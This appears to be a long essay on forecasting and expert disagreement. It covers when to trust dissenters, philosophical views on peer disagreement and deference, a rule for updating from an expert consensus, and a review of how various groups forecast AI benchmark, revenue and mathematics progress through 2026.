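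Listeners in 2006 could have followed the steps of Roubini's argument and asked which one the optimists rejected. They could also have known that economists' consensus forecasts tend to miss even ordinary recessions. The consensus had usually predicted continued growth before earlier recessions too, so its prediction of growth in 2006 was weak evidence against Roubini. Nobody in the audience could have been sure of the timing or scale of the downturn.

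The people who were right about that crisis were much less reliable afterwards. In October 2010 Roubini put the chance of a second US recession at 40%, and none followed. Under what FT Alphaville calls the "40 per cent rule", a forecaster who says 40% can claim to have given a warning if the event happens, and to have thought it unlikely if it doesn't. Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst, became famous in 2007 for correctly warning that Citigroup would have to cut its dividend. In 2010 she predicted a wave of defaults by American towns and cities, which never came.

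For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Two Australians, the pathologist Robin Warren and the trainee physician Barry Marshall, thought a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, was responsible. In 1984 they reported in *The Lancet* that they had found it in almost all their patients with ulcers. In a trial that Marshall's group published in 1988, ulcers came back within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacterium and in 21% of those who no longer had it. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

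Before the trial, a skeptic could have known that the two had looked at something most specialists had not examined, and that others could repeat the observation. Their claim was also cheap to test, since antibiotics should stop ulcers from returning if bacteria cause them. The skeptic only had to think the theory likely enough to be worth a trial, without deciding whether to trust an unknown pathologist over the whole profession.

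These cases can't show how often dissenters are right, because people remember the ones who were right and nobody keeps a list of the trainee physicians whose theories failed.

### What sets skilled dissenters apart

The Good Judgment Project measured many traits that might predict accuracy, and past accuracy predicted it best. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, report most of the correlations below, which come from 743 people over two years. The first is the year-to-year figure that Kokotajlo gives. A positive number means that people who had more of the trait forecast better:

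| Trait or circumstance | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous year | 0.65 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Score on a test of pattern recognition | 0.23 |
| Score on a test of political knowledge | 0.18–0.20 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Self-reported open-mindedness | 0.10 |

People's self-ratings on a fox-to-hedgehog scale had no significant correlation with their accuracy. The rating came from one crude question, so the result doesn't refute Tetlock's earlier finding, but it does suggest that a dissenter's claim to be open-minded and eclectic is little reason to trust them.

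A forecaster's record can be useful even if it is fairly short. Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed, when people had attempted an average of only 15. The two groups remained more than half a standard deviation apart over the next 174 questions. But the record has to include every forecast, because fifteen forecasts selected by a dissenter's admirers are about as weak as evidence of skill as one lucky prediction of a crash.

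When forecasters have no track record yet, their distance from the crowd is some evidence of their accuracy. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, argue from simulations that people whose answers converge tend to be more accurate, provided that their estimates are independent and unbiased. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, scoring people against the crowd's forecast works almost as well as scoring them against what happened. So someone who disagrees with the crowd about nearly everything is probably a poor forecaster, while someone who is close to it on most questions but far from it on one is more likely to have noticed something.

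However, scoring people by how close they are to the crowd always penalizes a dissenter who is right. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe an alternative called a contribution score, which measures how much the group's accuracy changes when one person's forecast is left out. Suppose 19 people give an event 60% and one person gives it 90%. The average is 61.5% with that person and 60% without them. Including them improves the group's Brier score from 0.160 to 0.148 if the event happens and worsens it from 0.360 to 0.378 if it doesn't.

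When a group forecasts 60% and a dissenter forecasts 90%, including the dissenter helps the group on average if such events happen more than about 61% of the time. A dissenter can therefore be badly overconfident and still be worth including. Replacing the group's forecast with the dissenter's would be an improvement only if such events happened more than 75% of the time. A good contribution score justifies giving a dissenter's forecast some weight, but adopting that forecast requires much better evidence.

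A claim can be scored only if it has a date and a probability. Tetlock and colleagues describe how experts whose forecasts failed would say that the event had almost happened, or that it would still happen eventually. Someone who only says "eventually" can't build a track record, good or bad. Marshall and Warren's theory led to a prediction that doctors could check within a year. Dissenters on slower questions can similarly name something they expect to see in the next year or two that most experts don't.

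## How much weight should a researcher give their own view?

Suppose a researcher reads the arguments, concludes that an event is 40% likely, and then learns that a panel of experts puts it at 10%. Formulas for combining forecasts don't settle what the researcher should believe, because they need numbers that nobody can supply for AI forecasts made decades ahead. Philosophers have long debated such cases, and forecasters and safety researchers have debated them too. The main dispute is whether a person's own view deserves any extra weight because it is theirs.

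### Why disagreement is puzzling

Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people start from the same probabilities ("priors"), and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those updated probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

The theorem works because an opinion carries information about what its holder has seen. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson make this point in a passage that Econlib (2015) reproduces. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, gives an example from Hal Finney. Somebody flips two coins, shows one to you and the other to a friend, and asks you each for the probability that both are heads. Both are heads, so you each say 50%. Anyone who had seen tails would have said 0%, so once you hear each other's answers,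 you both know that both coins are heads. You then both move to 100%, which shows that learning from someone's opinion doesn't always mean moving toward it.

The conditions of Aumann's agreement theorem rarely hold for AI forecasts. Experts who compare AI with electricity don't share priors with experts who compare it with a more capable species. A published median isn't common knowledge in Aumann's sense, because the panelists never learn what its readers think. People also make mistakes when they update. If two people still disagree about AI after a long discussion, at least one of the conditions has failed, but the theorem doesn't show which of them should change their view.

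### Giving a peer equal weight

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Over many past dinners, each has been right equally often when they disagreed, and neither is more tired or drunk tonight. Christensen concludes that each should now think the two answers about equally likely. Similarly, he thinks that two meteorologists with equally good records who study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45% should each move toward the other's estimate.

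Christensen argues that people who disagree about the same evidence can't keep their own views just because both views could be reasonable. In his example, two doctors have the same evidence about a very sick patient. One gives theory A a 65% chance of being right, and the other gives it 35%. If theory A is right, the best treatment is excruciating. The first doctor can hardly admit that 35% is as well supported as 65% and then order the painful treatment because 65% is their own number. They must either think their colleague misjudged the evidence or move toward the colleague's view.

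Philosophers call two people "epistemic peers" when they are equally likely to be right about a question. The equal weight view holds that peers should give each other's opinions as much weight as their own. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) defends this view with an argument about horse races. Suppose you and a friend seem equally good at judging which horse won, and whenever you disagree you are entitled to be 70% sure that you are right. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right about 70 times and could conclude that you are the better judge, even if nobody had told you the results. That conclusion is absurd, because you have learned only that you often disagree. Elga therefore argues that when you disagree, your probability of being right should be whatever you would have given before you judged the race. That is 50% if your friend is a peer, and less if your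 friend is a better judge than you.

Elga allows the circumstances of a disagreement to affect how much weight you give your own view. If you work out that each person owes $28 for a modest dinner and your friend says $280, you can be confident that your friend is wrong, because before doing the calculation you would have expected that anyone whose answer looked absurd to you had probably made the mistake. If your friend finds $28 just as absurd, and you have each been right equally often in past disputes like this, you should be 50% confident that you are right.

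The usual objection is that the equal weight view makes people spineless. Thoughtful people disagree about nearly every political and philosophical question, so anyone who counted them all as peers would have to give up almost all their convictions. Elga replies that people have fewer peers than they think. If Ann opposes Beth on abortion, she probably also thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she doesn't think Beth is as likely as herself to be right about abortion.

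This reply lets Ann keep her convictions, but it would also let two camps of AI researchers ignore each other, since each thinks the other is wrong about related questions. Elga accepts that people should defer much more than they do, particularly to someone who shares most of their outlook. Unlike Ann, researchers can also check who was right about some of the questions related to AGI, because those resolve within a year or two.

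### Does it matter who reasoned better?

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence behind a disagreement. Suppose two people have the same evidence, and one says 80% while the other says 20%. Under equal weight, both should move to 50%, whether the evidence supports 20% or 80%. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 30%, but both people misread it and say 70% and 90%. Under equal weight, it is reasonable for them to split the difference and believe 80%, even though both estimates were mistaken.

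Kelly argues that what people should believe depends on both the original evidence and how their peers responded to it. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture. A colleague studies it carefully and declares it unsound. The mathematician's confidence should fall a little, but not to 50%, because a valid proof that its author correctly recognizes as valid is very strong evidence. If every other mathematician independently rejects the proof, however, its author can't reasonably stay nearly certain. As the number of peers grows, their opinions count for more and the original evidence for less, until Kelly's view and the equal weight view recommend nearly the same belief.

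Kelly's view is hard to apply because someone who has misread the evidence can feel exactly as sure as someone who has read it correctly, so both will think they are entitled to hold firm. Kelly answers that people can judge the quality of their own reasoning to some extent, though not perfectly. That is more convincing for a proof, which a mathematician can recheck line by line, than for a forecast about 2040, which rests on judgments about trends and analogies. A researcher who wants to rely on the quality of their reasoning should have an argument whose steps other people can check.

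Kelly's mathematician also took care that the colleagues didn't influence one another. AI panelists probably make many of the same errors, so a large panel should outweigh a researcher's own evidence by less than its size suggests.

### Strong modesty and its critics

Lewis defends a stronger position than most philosophers do. He argues that a person's own conviction should count no more than that of one other equally good judge, and that people who know more should count for much more. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges who have shared all their reasons, but Adam gives an 80% chance that a tree is an oak and Beatrice gives 40%. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees, should say 60%. If Adam and Beatrice disagreed about 10,000 trees, he would make smaller errors by averaging their forecasts than by favoring either of them. Adam and Beatrice know everything that Oliver knows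 about their reliability, so Lewis thinks they should average too. If Adam then moves from the average back toward his own forecast, he counts his own judgment twice.

In practice, Lewis recommends finding the people most likely to know the answer, believing them if they agree, and having little confidence in any answer if they don't. Lewis contrasts this with Nick Beckstead's milder view that one should start from something like the common sense of the most capable people and hesitate to depart from it without good reason.

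Lewis's advice can leave a researcher with very little to say about AI. In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a doctoral student who studies AI takes a modest approach and puts the chance that human-level AI arrives within 10 to 40 years at anywhere from 5% to 95%. If it does arrive, the student puts the chance of a catastrophically bad outcome at anywhere from 0.1% to 95%.

Critics of modesty argue that it makes people throw away evidence about themselves. Believing that one reasons well is weak evidence of accuracy, because cranks believe it too, but a person may also know that they have scored their past forecasts and done well. The critics compare this with dreaming. If a third of the moments in which people believe they are awake are dreams, someone who used only that fact would give a 33% chance that they are dreaming now. People who are awake have much better evidence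 than that, even though dreamers don't notice that they lack it.

This is a good argument for using specific evidence about oneself, but only some of that evidence, such as a scored forecasting record, separates a good forecaster from a crank. Cranks also feel that they have seen through the experts, so a researcher can't use that feeling to tell which they are.

The critics also point out that most people believe in God, so a modest person who doesn't must be trusting their own judgment somewhere. Lewis gives God's existence a probability of about 10%. He argues that most believers did not reach their belief independently and that better-informed people tend to be atheists. That answer is consistent with modesty, but it relies on Lewis's own judgment of whose opinions count.

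Some critics also think that outsiders can predict where experts will fail, because a profession may reward something other than being right. Lewis replies that outsiders must still explain why they would do better than the experts. Amateur economists may share professionals' ideological biases, and know less. Even a drug company that cares only about sales finds it easier to produce favorable evidence for a drug that works than for one that doesn't.

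Lewis has looked at people with a reputation for being "correct contrarians" and has the impression, without having counted, that they are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not. If this is accurate, a good contrarian's dissent should lower a researcher's confidence in the consensus without making the contrarian's view the most likely one.

If everyone deferred, nobody would find the experts' mistakes. Lewis accepts this and recommends that people develop their own views and argue for them, while recognizing that those views are probably wrong. Someone who defers completely, copying a forecaster's date for AGI without understanding the reasons behind it, also can't revise that date when news arrives until the forecaster does. And a person who thinks that every prominent forecaster knows more than they do might as well pick one at random, although taking the mean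 of their forecasts would be more accurate on average.

### Starting from the consensus odds

These positions differ less in practice if a researcher asks what they know that the experts don't. Elga gives an example that leads to a usable rule. A weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, but she doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You shouldn't adopt her 5%, and you shouldn't ignore it either. You should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. Elga writes this as

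P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X)

where H is the claim, P′ is the advisor's set of probabilities and X is your extra evidence. With odds, the same rule becomes a multiplication:

new odds = consensus odds × P′(X | H) / P′(X | not H)

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, *given everything the experts already know*.

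If the experts lack all of the evidence, a likelihood ratio of 3 takes a 10% consensus from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 3 to 9, or 25%. Now suppose the experts had already counted half of the evidence, measured in log-odds. The researcher should multiply by the square root of 3, about 1.73, instead of 3. The odds become 1.73 to 9, or 16%. In general, if the experts have already counted a share s of the evidence, the researcher should raise the likelihood ratio to the power 1 − s:

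| Share the experts have already counted | Evidence 3 times as likely if the claim is true | Evidence 10 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 53% |
| A quarter | 20% | 38% |
| Half | 16% | 26% |
| Three-quarters | 13% | 16% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

In the right-hand column, a researcher with very strong evidence can justify 53% if the experts have seen none of it, but only 16% if they have counted three-quarters of it.

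The researcher may not know whether the experts have counted all of the evidence or none of it. If the two are equally likely, the researcher's estimate is about 17.5%, halfway between 10% and 25%. The same rule lowers a 10% consensus to about 4% when the evidence is three times as likely if the claim is false.

The rule is to accept the experts' judgment of everything they have seen and correct only for what they haven't. Elga thinks such complete deference is rarely justified outside idealized cases. A researcher who believes the experts have misjudged the evidence they already have is instead claiming to be a better judge than the experts. A better record on similar questions could support that claim, but new evidence can't.

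### What have the experts already counted?

People tend to overestimate how much of their evidence is new to the experts. Lewis gives the example of a student who learns in an introductory economics course that a minimum wage must leave some workers unemployed. Yet 38 leading economists, all of whom had taken introductory economics, were about evenly divided when polled on whether a minimum wage would cause low-skilled workers to lose jobs.

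An argument feels new to someone who has just come across it. The experts may have considered it years ago, found it weak and stopped mentioning it, so its absence from their recent work proves little. It may also be in papers that the newcomer hasn't read. And because people like their own arguments, they overestimate how strong and how new they are. The doctoral student therefore won't accept a direct argument about AI risk without a convincing explanation of why all the experts on the other side failed to consider it properly.

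A researcher can sometimes explain why their view differs from the experts'. Many of the AI researchers who answered ESPAI's question about extinction had hardly thought about the subject, so an argument that is well known to safety researchers may be new to them. Respondents can't have seen evidence that appeared after a survey closed, but they may have expected something like it. If a panel already thought that AI would probably pass a certain test this year, the news that it passed should move a researcher only slightly from the panel's forecast.

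The best way for a researcher to judge how much weight to give their own view is to show the experts their evidence. Suppose the researcher believes the evidence is three times as likely if the claim is true, but after reading it the experts move only from 10% to 12%. Their odds have gone up by a factor of about 1.2 instead of 3. Either the experts had already counted most of the evidence or they think it is weaker than the researcher does. Lewis would advise the researcher to lower their own estimate of its strength, and warns against concluding that the experts can't understand it.

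Lewis passes on Pablo Stafforini's suggestion for settling such disputes. A contrarian and a skeptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's work. If the expert moves significantly toward the contrarian's view, the skeptic pays the fee, and if not, the contrarian does. To make the bet, the contrarian must predict how far an informed reader will move, which is almost exactly what the rule requires them to estimate.

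### When experts defer to one another

The consensus may count some opinions more than once. In another of Lewis's examples, Adam says 80%, and Beatrice and Charlie each think 40% from their own reading. Their average should be 53%. But Beatrice moves halfway toward Adam's view and reports 60%, which raises the average to 60%. That average gives Adam's opinion one and a half times its proper weight and Beatrice's only half.

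The distortion is much larger when many people defer to the same person. Suppose a well-known researcher gives AI catastrophe an 80% chance, and nine colleagues would each say 20% based on their own reading of the evidence. Each colleague moves halfway toward the famous researcher and reports 50%. The ten reports average 53%, compared with 26% if nobody had deferred, and the famous researcher's opinion has 55% of the weight in that average. A newcomer who sees ten estimates between 50% and 80% may mistake them for ten independent judgments and defer to them in turn.

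A comment on the EA Forum's copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes unpublished simulations in which people guess a cow's weight one after another. Each person announces a weighted average of their own observation and the average of the guesses so far. Deferring in this way makes nearly every guess more accurate than the person's own observation, but the more people defer, the more slowly the crowd's average approaches the true weight. If everyone gives the running average half the weight, the average of 100 guesses is only about as accurate as that of 42 independent guesses. If everyone gives the running average 90% of the weight, the average of 100 guesses is about as accurate as that of two independent guesses.

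Lewis's remedy is for people to publish their independent impression and usually keep their all-things-considered forecast to themselves, so that others can combine the impressions without counting anyone twice. Until forecasters routinely do this, agreement within a close-knit group is weak evidence. The doctoral student would hardly change their forecast after learning that someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded it. The safety leaders' answers don't show whether they reached their similar dates for AGI separately or whether many of them follow the same few forecasters.

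Experts on a broad panel may also defer to others, for example to older surveys. A researcher who suspects this should assume the panel has fewer independent opinions than members and give somewhat more weight to their own independent judgment.

### Does modesty undermine itself?

The philosopher Brian Weatherson observes that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position that other philosophers dispute. If only 30% of them accept it, someone who follows it should apparently become only about 30% confident in it. But then they have less reason to defer to the other 70%, and it is unclear how confident in it they should end up. Lewis admits that only a minority of epistemologists accept views like this.

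Lewis offers two partial replies. First, the philosophers who reject modesty may be arguing that people are entitled to hold firm, not that doing so makes them more accurate. Second, many theories, including milder forms of modesty, have trouble when applied to themselves, so Lewis proposes being modest about everything except modesty. Lewis calls this solution inelegant, and it looks like special pleading.

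Researchers who want accurate forecasts have a better reply, because they don't need philosophers' approval to use a method that works. In scored forecasts, the average has usually been more accurate than the typical individual, and only a small minority of forecasters have beaten the crowd year after year. That evidence supports giving other people's forecasts substantial weight. It doesn't support Lewis's strongest claim, that one's own view should never count for more than one peer's, because someone with independent evidence can deserve far more weight.

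### Choosing the experts is a judgment too

Before deferring to the experts, a researcher has to decide who the experts are. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether bombs vastly more powerful than any existing ones would soon be possible. Specialists in explosives would generally have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To choose the physicists, the person asking would have had to recognize that the question was about physics.

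For AI risk, the choice of experts can matter more than the evidence. Evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true would take a researcher from ESPAI's median of 5% to 14%, or from the safety leaders' median of 25% to 50%. Starting from the safety leaders instead of ESPAI multiplies the odds by about six, which is twice the factor that the evidence supplies. (The questions weren't identical, so the comparison is rough.)

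This objection shows that deference can't replace a person's own judgment. Lewis concedes this and says people need some initial beliefs about who is reliable before they can defer to anyone. But judging who is likely to know the answer is often easier than answering the question directly. For example, a person who can't forecast rain can still find out which forecaster has the better record.

Lewis suggests several ways to make the choice less arbitrary. One is to see which of two groups persuades the other when they talk, since that group probably understood the question better. Another is to divide the question. Astronomers who thought space travel was impossible agreed with the early rocket scientists about the acceleration a spacecraft would need, but knew little about whether anyone could build a rocket that achieved it. Similarly, someone asking when AI will transform the economy could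 rely on AI researchers for what the systems will be able to do and on economists for how quickly companies will adopt them.

A researcher should also choose the experts before looking at their forecasts, for the same reason that Elga asks people to rate a friend's reliability before the disagreement. Otherwise it is too easy to favor experts who already agree with the researcher. If two groups still seem equally trustworthy, the researcher can apply the rule to each and average the results. With the numbers above, the average is about 32%.

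## Who has forecast AI progress best so far?

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, but many people have one on shorter-term questions, such as how AI systems will score on benchmarks the following year. On those questions, nearly every group has expected too little progress, and people who follow AI closely have usually been more accurate than generalists with excellent records on other subjects. Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs, politics and public opinion have more often expected too much too soon.

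### Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. They also answered shorter-range questions, and 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. On four questions about AI, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

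| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (math contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave the four actual outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but both groups thought each outcome was less likely than not.

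The superforecasters' better forecasts on other subjects made up for their worse ones on AI. Both groups greatly overestimated progress in green technology, but the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. A habit of expecting little change would explain why the superforecasters did worse on AI and better on climate technology.

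Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, by about as much as a participant at the 3rd percentile trails the median participant.

Individual participants did not beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions favored these rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a single forecaster's. It perhaps beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

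The XPT results fit an earlier experiment. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict AI's scores on several benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU. A year later, the actual scores fell in the far right tail of their predictions. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt says that he and experts he had spoken to also expected too little progress, so he added his own forecasts for the second year. His forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still expected too little progress. Steinhardt was grading his own forecasts, but he had little room for bias because the benchmark scores were published.

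According to an analysis from the foundation Open Philanthropy, forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated AI benchmark scores. They overestimated growth in computing power, in counts of research papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. The author warned that nobody else had vetted the results.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP began in the summer of 2025, so only its shortest-range forecasts have had time to go right or wrong. Several already look too low:

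| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of tough programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes with 80% success, by the end of 2026 | Median expert 3.4 hours, superforecaster 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 8, 2026 |
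| FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | 23% of experts expected AI to saturate it by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | More than $100 billion by the summer of 2026 |

The experts' miss on LiveCodeBench is less dramatic than it looks because the test is so small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached the panel's 2030 score about five years early. A reader replied that the test set contained only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems that no model had solved before, and the panel's forecast of 14% for 2026 amounted to about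 two problems. The experts underestimated progress, but each problem is worth nearly seven points.

The time-horizon forecast is a better test, because the panel knew the starting point. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by December. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this result was already within the range of the groups' forecasts for the end of the year. The median expert had expected a gain of 1.9 hours in eight months, and AI had gained 1.6 within three weeks. The model had probably had this ability for some time before METR published the measurement, so the panel had partly underestimated what AI could already do rather than how fast it would improve.

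Extending the trend would not have helped here. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt calculated in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that METR's long-running trend pointed to a time horizon of 3 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026. The panel forecast about the same in the spring, and AI reached that level about seven months early. Extending trends did well on the XPT's mixture of questions, but progress on this one had sped up.

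### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

The broadest comparison of forecasters comes from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours and a member of the LEAP panel. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) argues that over the previous 18 months superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders overestimated it, slightly. His rule of thumb is to expect what the leaders predict within six months to take six to 18 months, which he says would have worked pretty well.

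Other sources support most of his figures. He gives 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI gives 40.7%. He says that OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) by July 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* puts OpenAI at over $40 billion and Anthropic at a reported $65 billion by the end of that month, or about $105 billion together. His figure of 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025 is harder to confirm. The Institute reported only 33%, and the difference may be due to changes in the benchmark's problems over time.

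Todd's ranking of the groups fits the older contests better than the recent ones. In the XPT, the experts were clearly ahead of the superforecasters on AI. But in LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the superforecasters expected slightly more near-term progress than the experts. The Institute reports that the two groups usually give similar forecasts, and that the experts tend to expect more progress when they differ. Superforecasters seem to have either learned from their early misses or started reading the same sources as the experts.

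Todd also graded himself. Of the five LEAP forecasts he describes, three fell within his stated range or look likely to, and the other two were far too slow. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. He attributes his errors partly to not knowing in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last. He often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also says he treated gains in test scores as additive, when they are multiplicative on the early part of the curve.

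The second mistake quickly leads to large errors. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, someone who expects it to gain two points every six months will forecast 10% two years after the first score. If the score keeps doubling every six months, it will reach 32% by then.

One group did get most of the benchmarks right. The AI Digest survey asked 421 people, most of them recruited through the project's newsletter and its posts on X, to forecast AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the outcomes:

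| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

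They overestimated one score, underestimated two and came very close on the other two. Some of them had an advantage because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24%. Still, a forecast of 40% was much better than most at the time.

These forecasters mostly expected human-level AI by 2040 and worried that it might go very badly, which Epoch AI calls fairly common views in the AI safety community. Their results are some evidence that safety researchers forecast the next year of AI progress better than broader panels do. But the forecasters volunteered because the subject interested them, and equally interested people with longer timelines might have done just as well.

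Even this group underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI figure from several months earlier. The correct baseline was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct baseline would have given about $19 billion.

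### The forecast that missed by decades

The 2024 round of ESPAI asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open math problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published a solution to one of those problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By October, Todd adds, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

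Groups that followed AI more closely also missed it, but by less. The 17 people who answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median date of December 2035 for a somewhat harder event, in which the AI works alone and a journal publishes the proof. Manifold's play-money market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31% in July 2025. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off".

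In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving one of the problems, or substantially helping to, by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030. Many of those with low forecasts argued that AI applies known techniques, whereas these problems need new concepts, and some thought solving them would take an entirely new kind of AI system. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were a year or a year and a half from solving one of the problems. The press later identified it as Navier–Stokes, which a rival company solved about two months after the period Hassabis gave had ended. The skeptics' main technical argument was wrong, and Hassabis's forecast, which they had ignored or dismissed as corporate talk, was nearly right.

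The skeptics may still score better on some forecasts. LEAP's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognizes the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. It cannot recognize a solution published in September 2026 before September 2028, so the forecasts for 2027 will resolve as "no", even though AI solved the problem in 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he noticed this rule and gave 2027 a 2% chance. He gave 2030 a 40% chance, about twice the median forecast of either the experts or the other superforecasters.

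Mayland will score well on both questions if the Clay Institute awards the prize by 2030, but it may not, since it took seven years to do so after the only earlier solution. A forecaster's score therefore depends partly on how carefully they read the question's rules. If Todd describes the ESPAI question correctly, this delay doesn't excuse the survey's 2054 forecast, because the question asked when AI would solve a problem, not when anyone would award a prize.

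### How the bold forecasters did

The best-known bold forecast is *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI reaches superhuman ability within a few years. The project estimates that reality has moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, an event forecast for 12 months after publication would arrive after 13 to 17 months. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. The project expected some delay, because the scenario showed the course it thought most likely and the project's median dates were later.

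The scenario was too slow on revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that it was also wrong to have China centralizing its AI labs by the middle of 2026, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* shows the same split. By Nardo's account, Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, then AI agents, and the size of 2024's largest training run, about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. He also expected a big surge in AI propaganda, AI that changes people's political views, and an internet divided into ideological camps, but has since conceded that he was mostly wrong about the first two. Five years is a long range for AI forecasts, and few people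 wrote down anything so specific in 2021. His success on the technology is impressive for that reason, though readers remember the essay because much of it came true.

The AI Digest survey offers a fairer comparison because everyone answered the same questions in advance. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists the staff who agreed to publish their names. Out of 413 forecasters, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. They did especially well at expecting fast progress on Cybench and little growth in public concern. They did worst where they forecast too much progress, as Larsen and Kokotajlo did on RE-Bench. Staff who did badly may have preferred to stay anonymous, but three places in the top tenth is still a good result.

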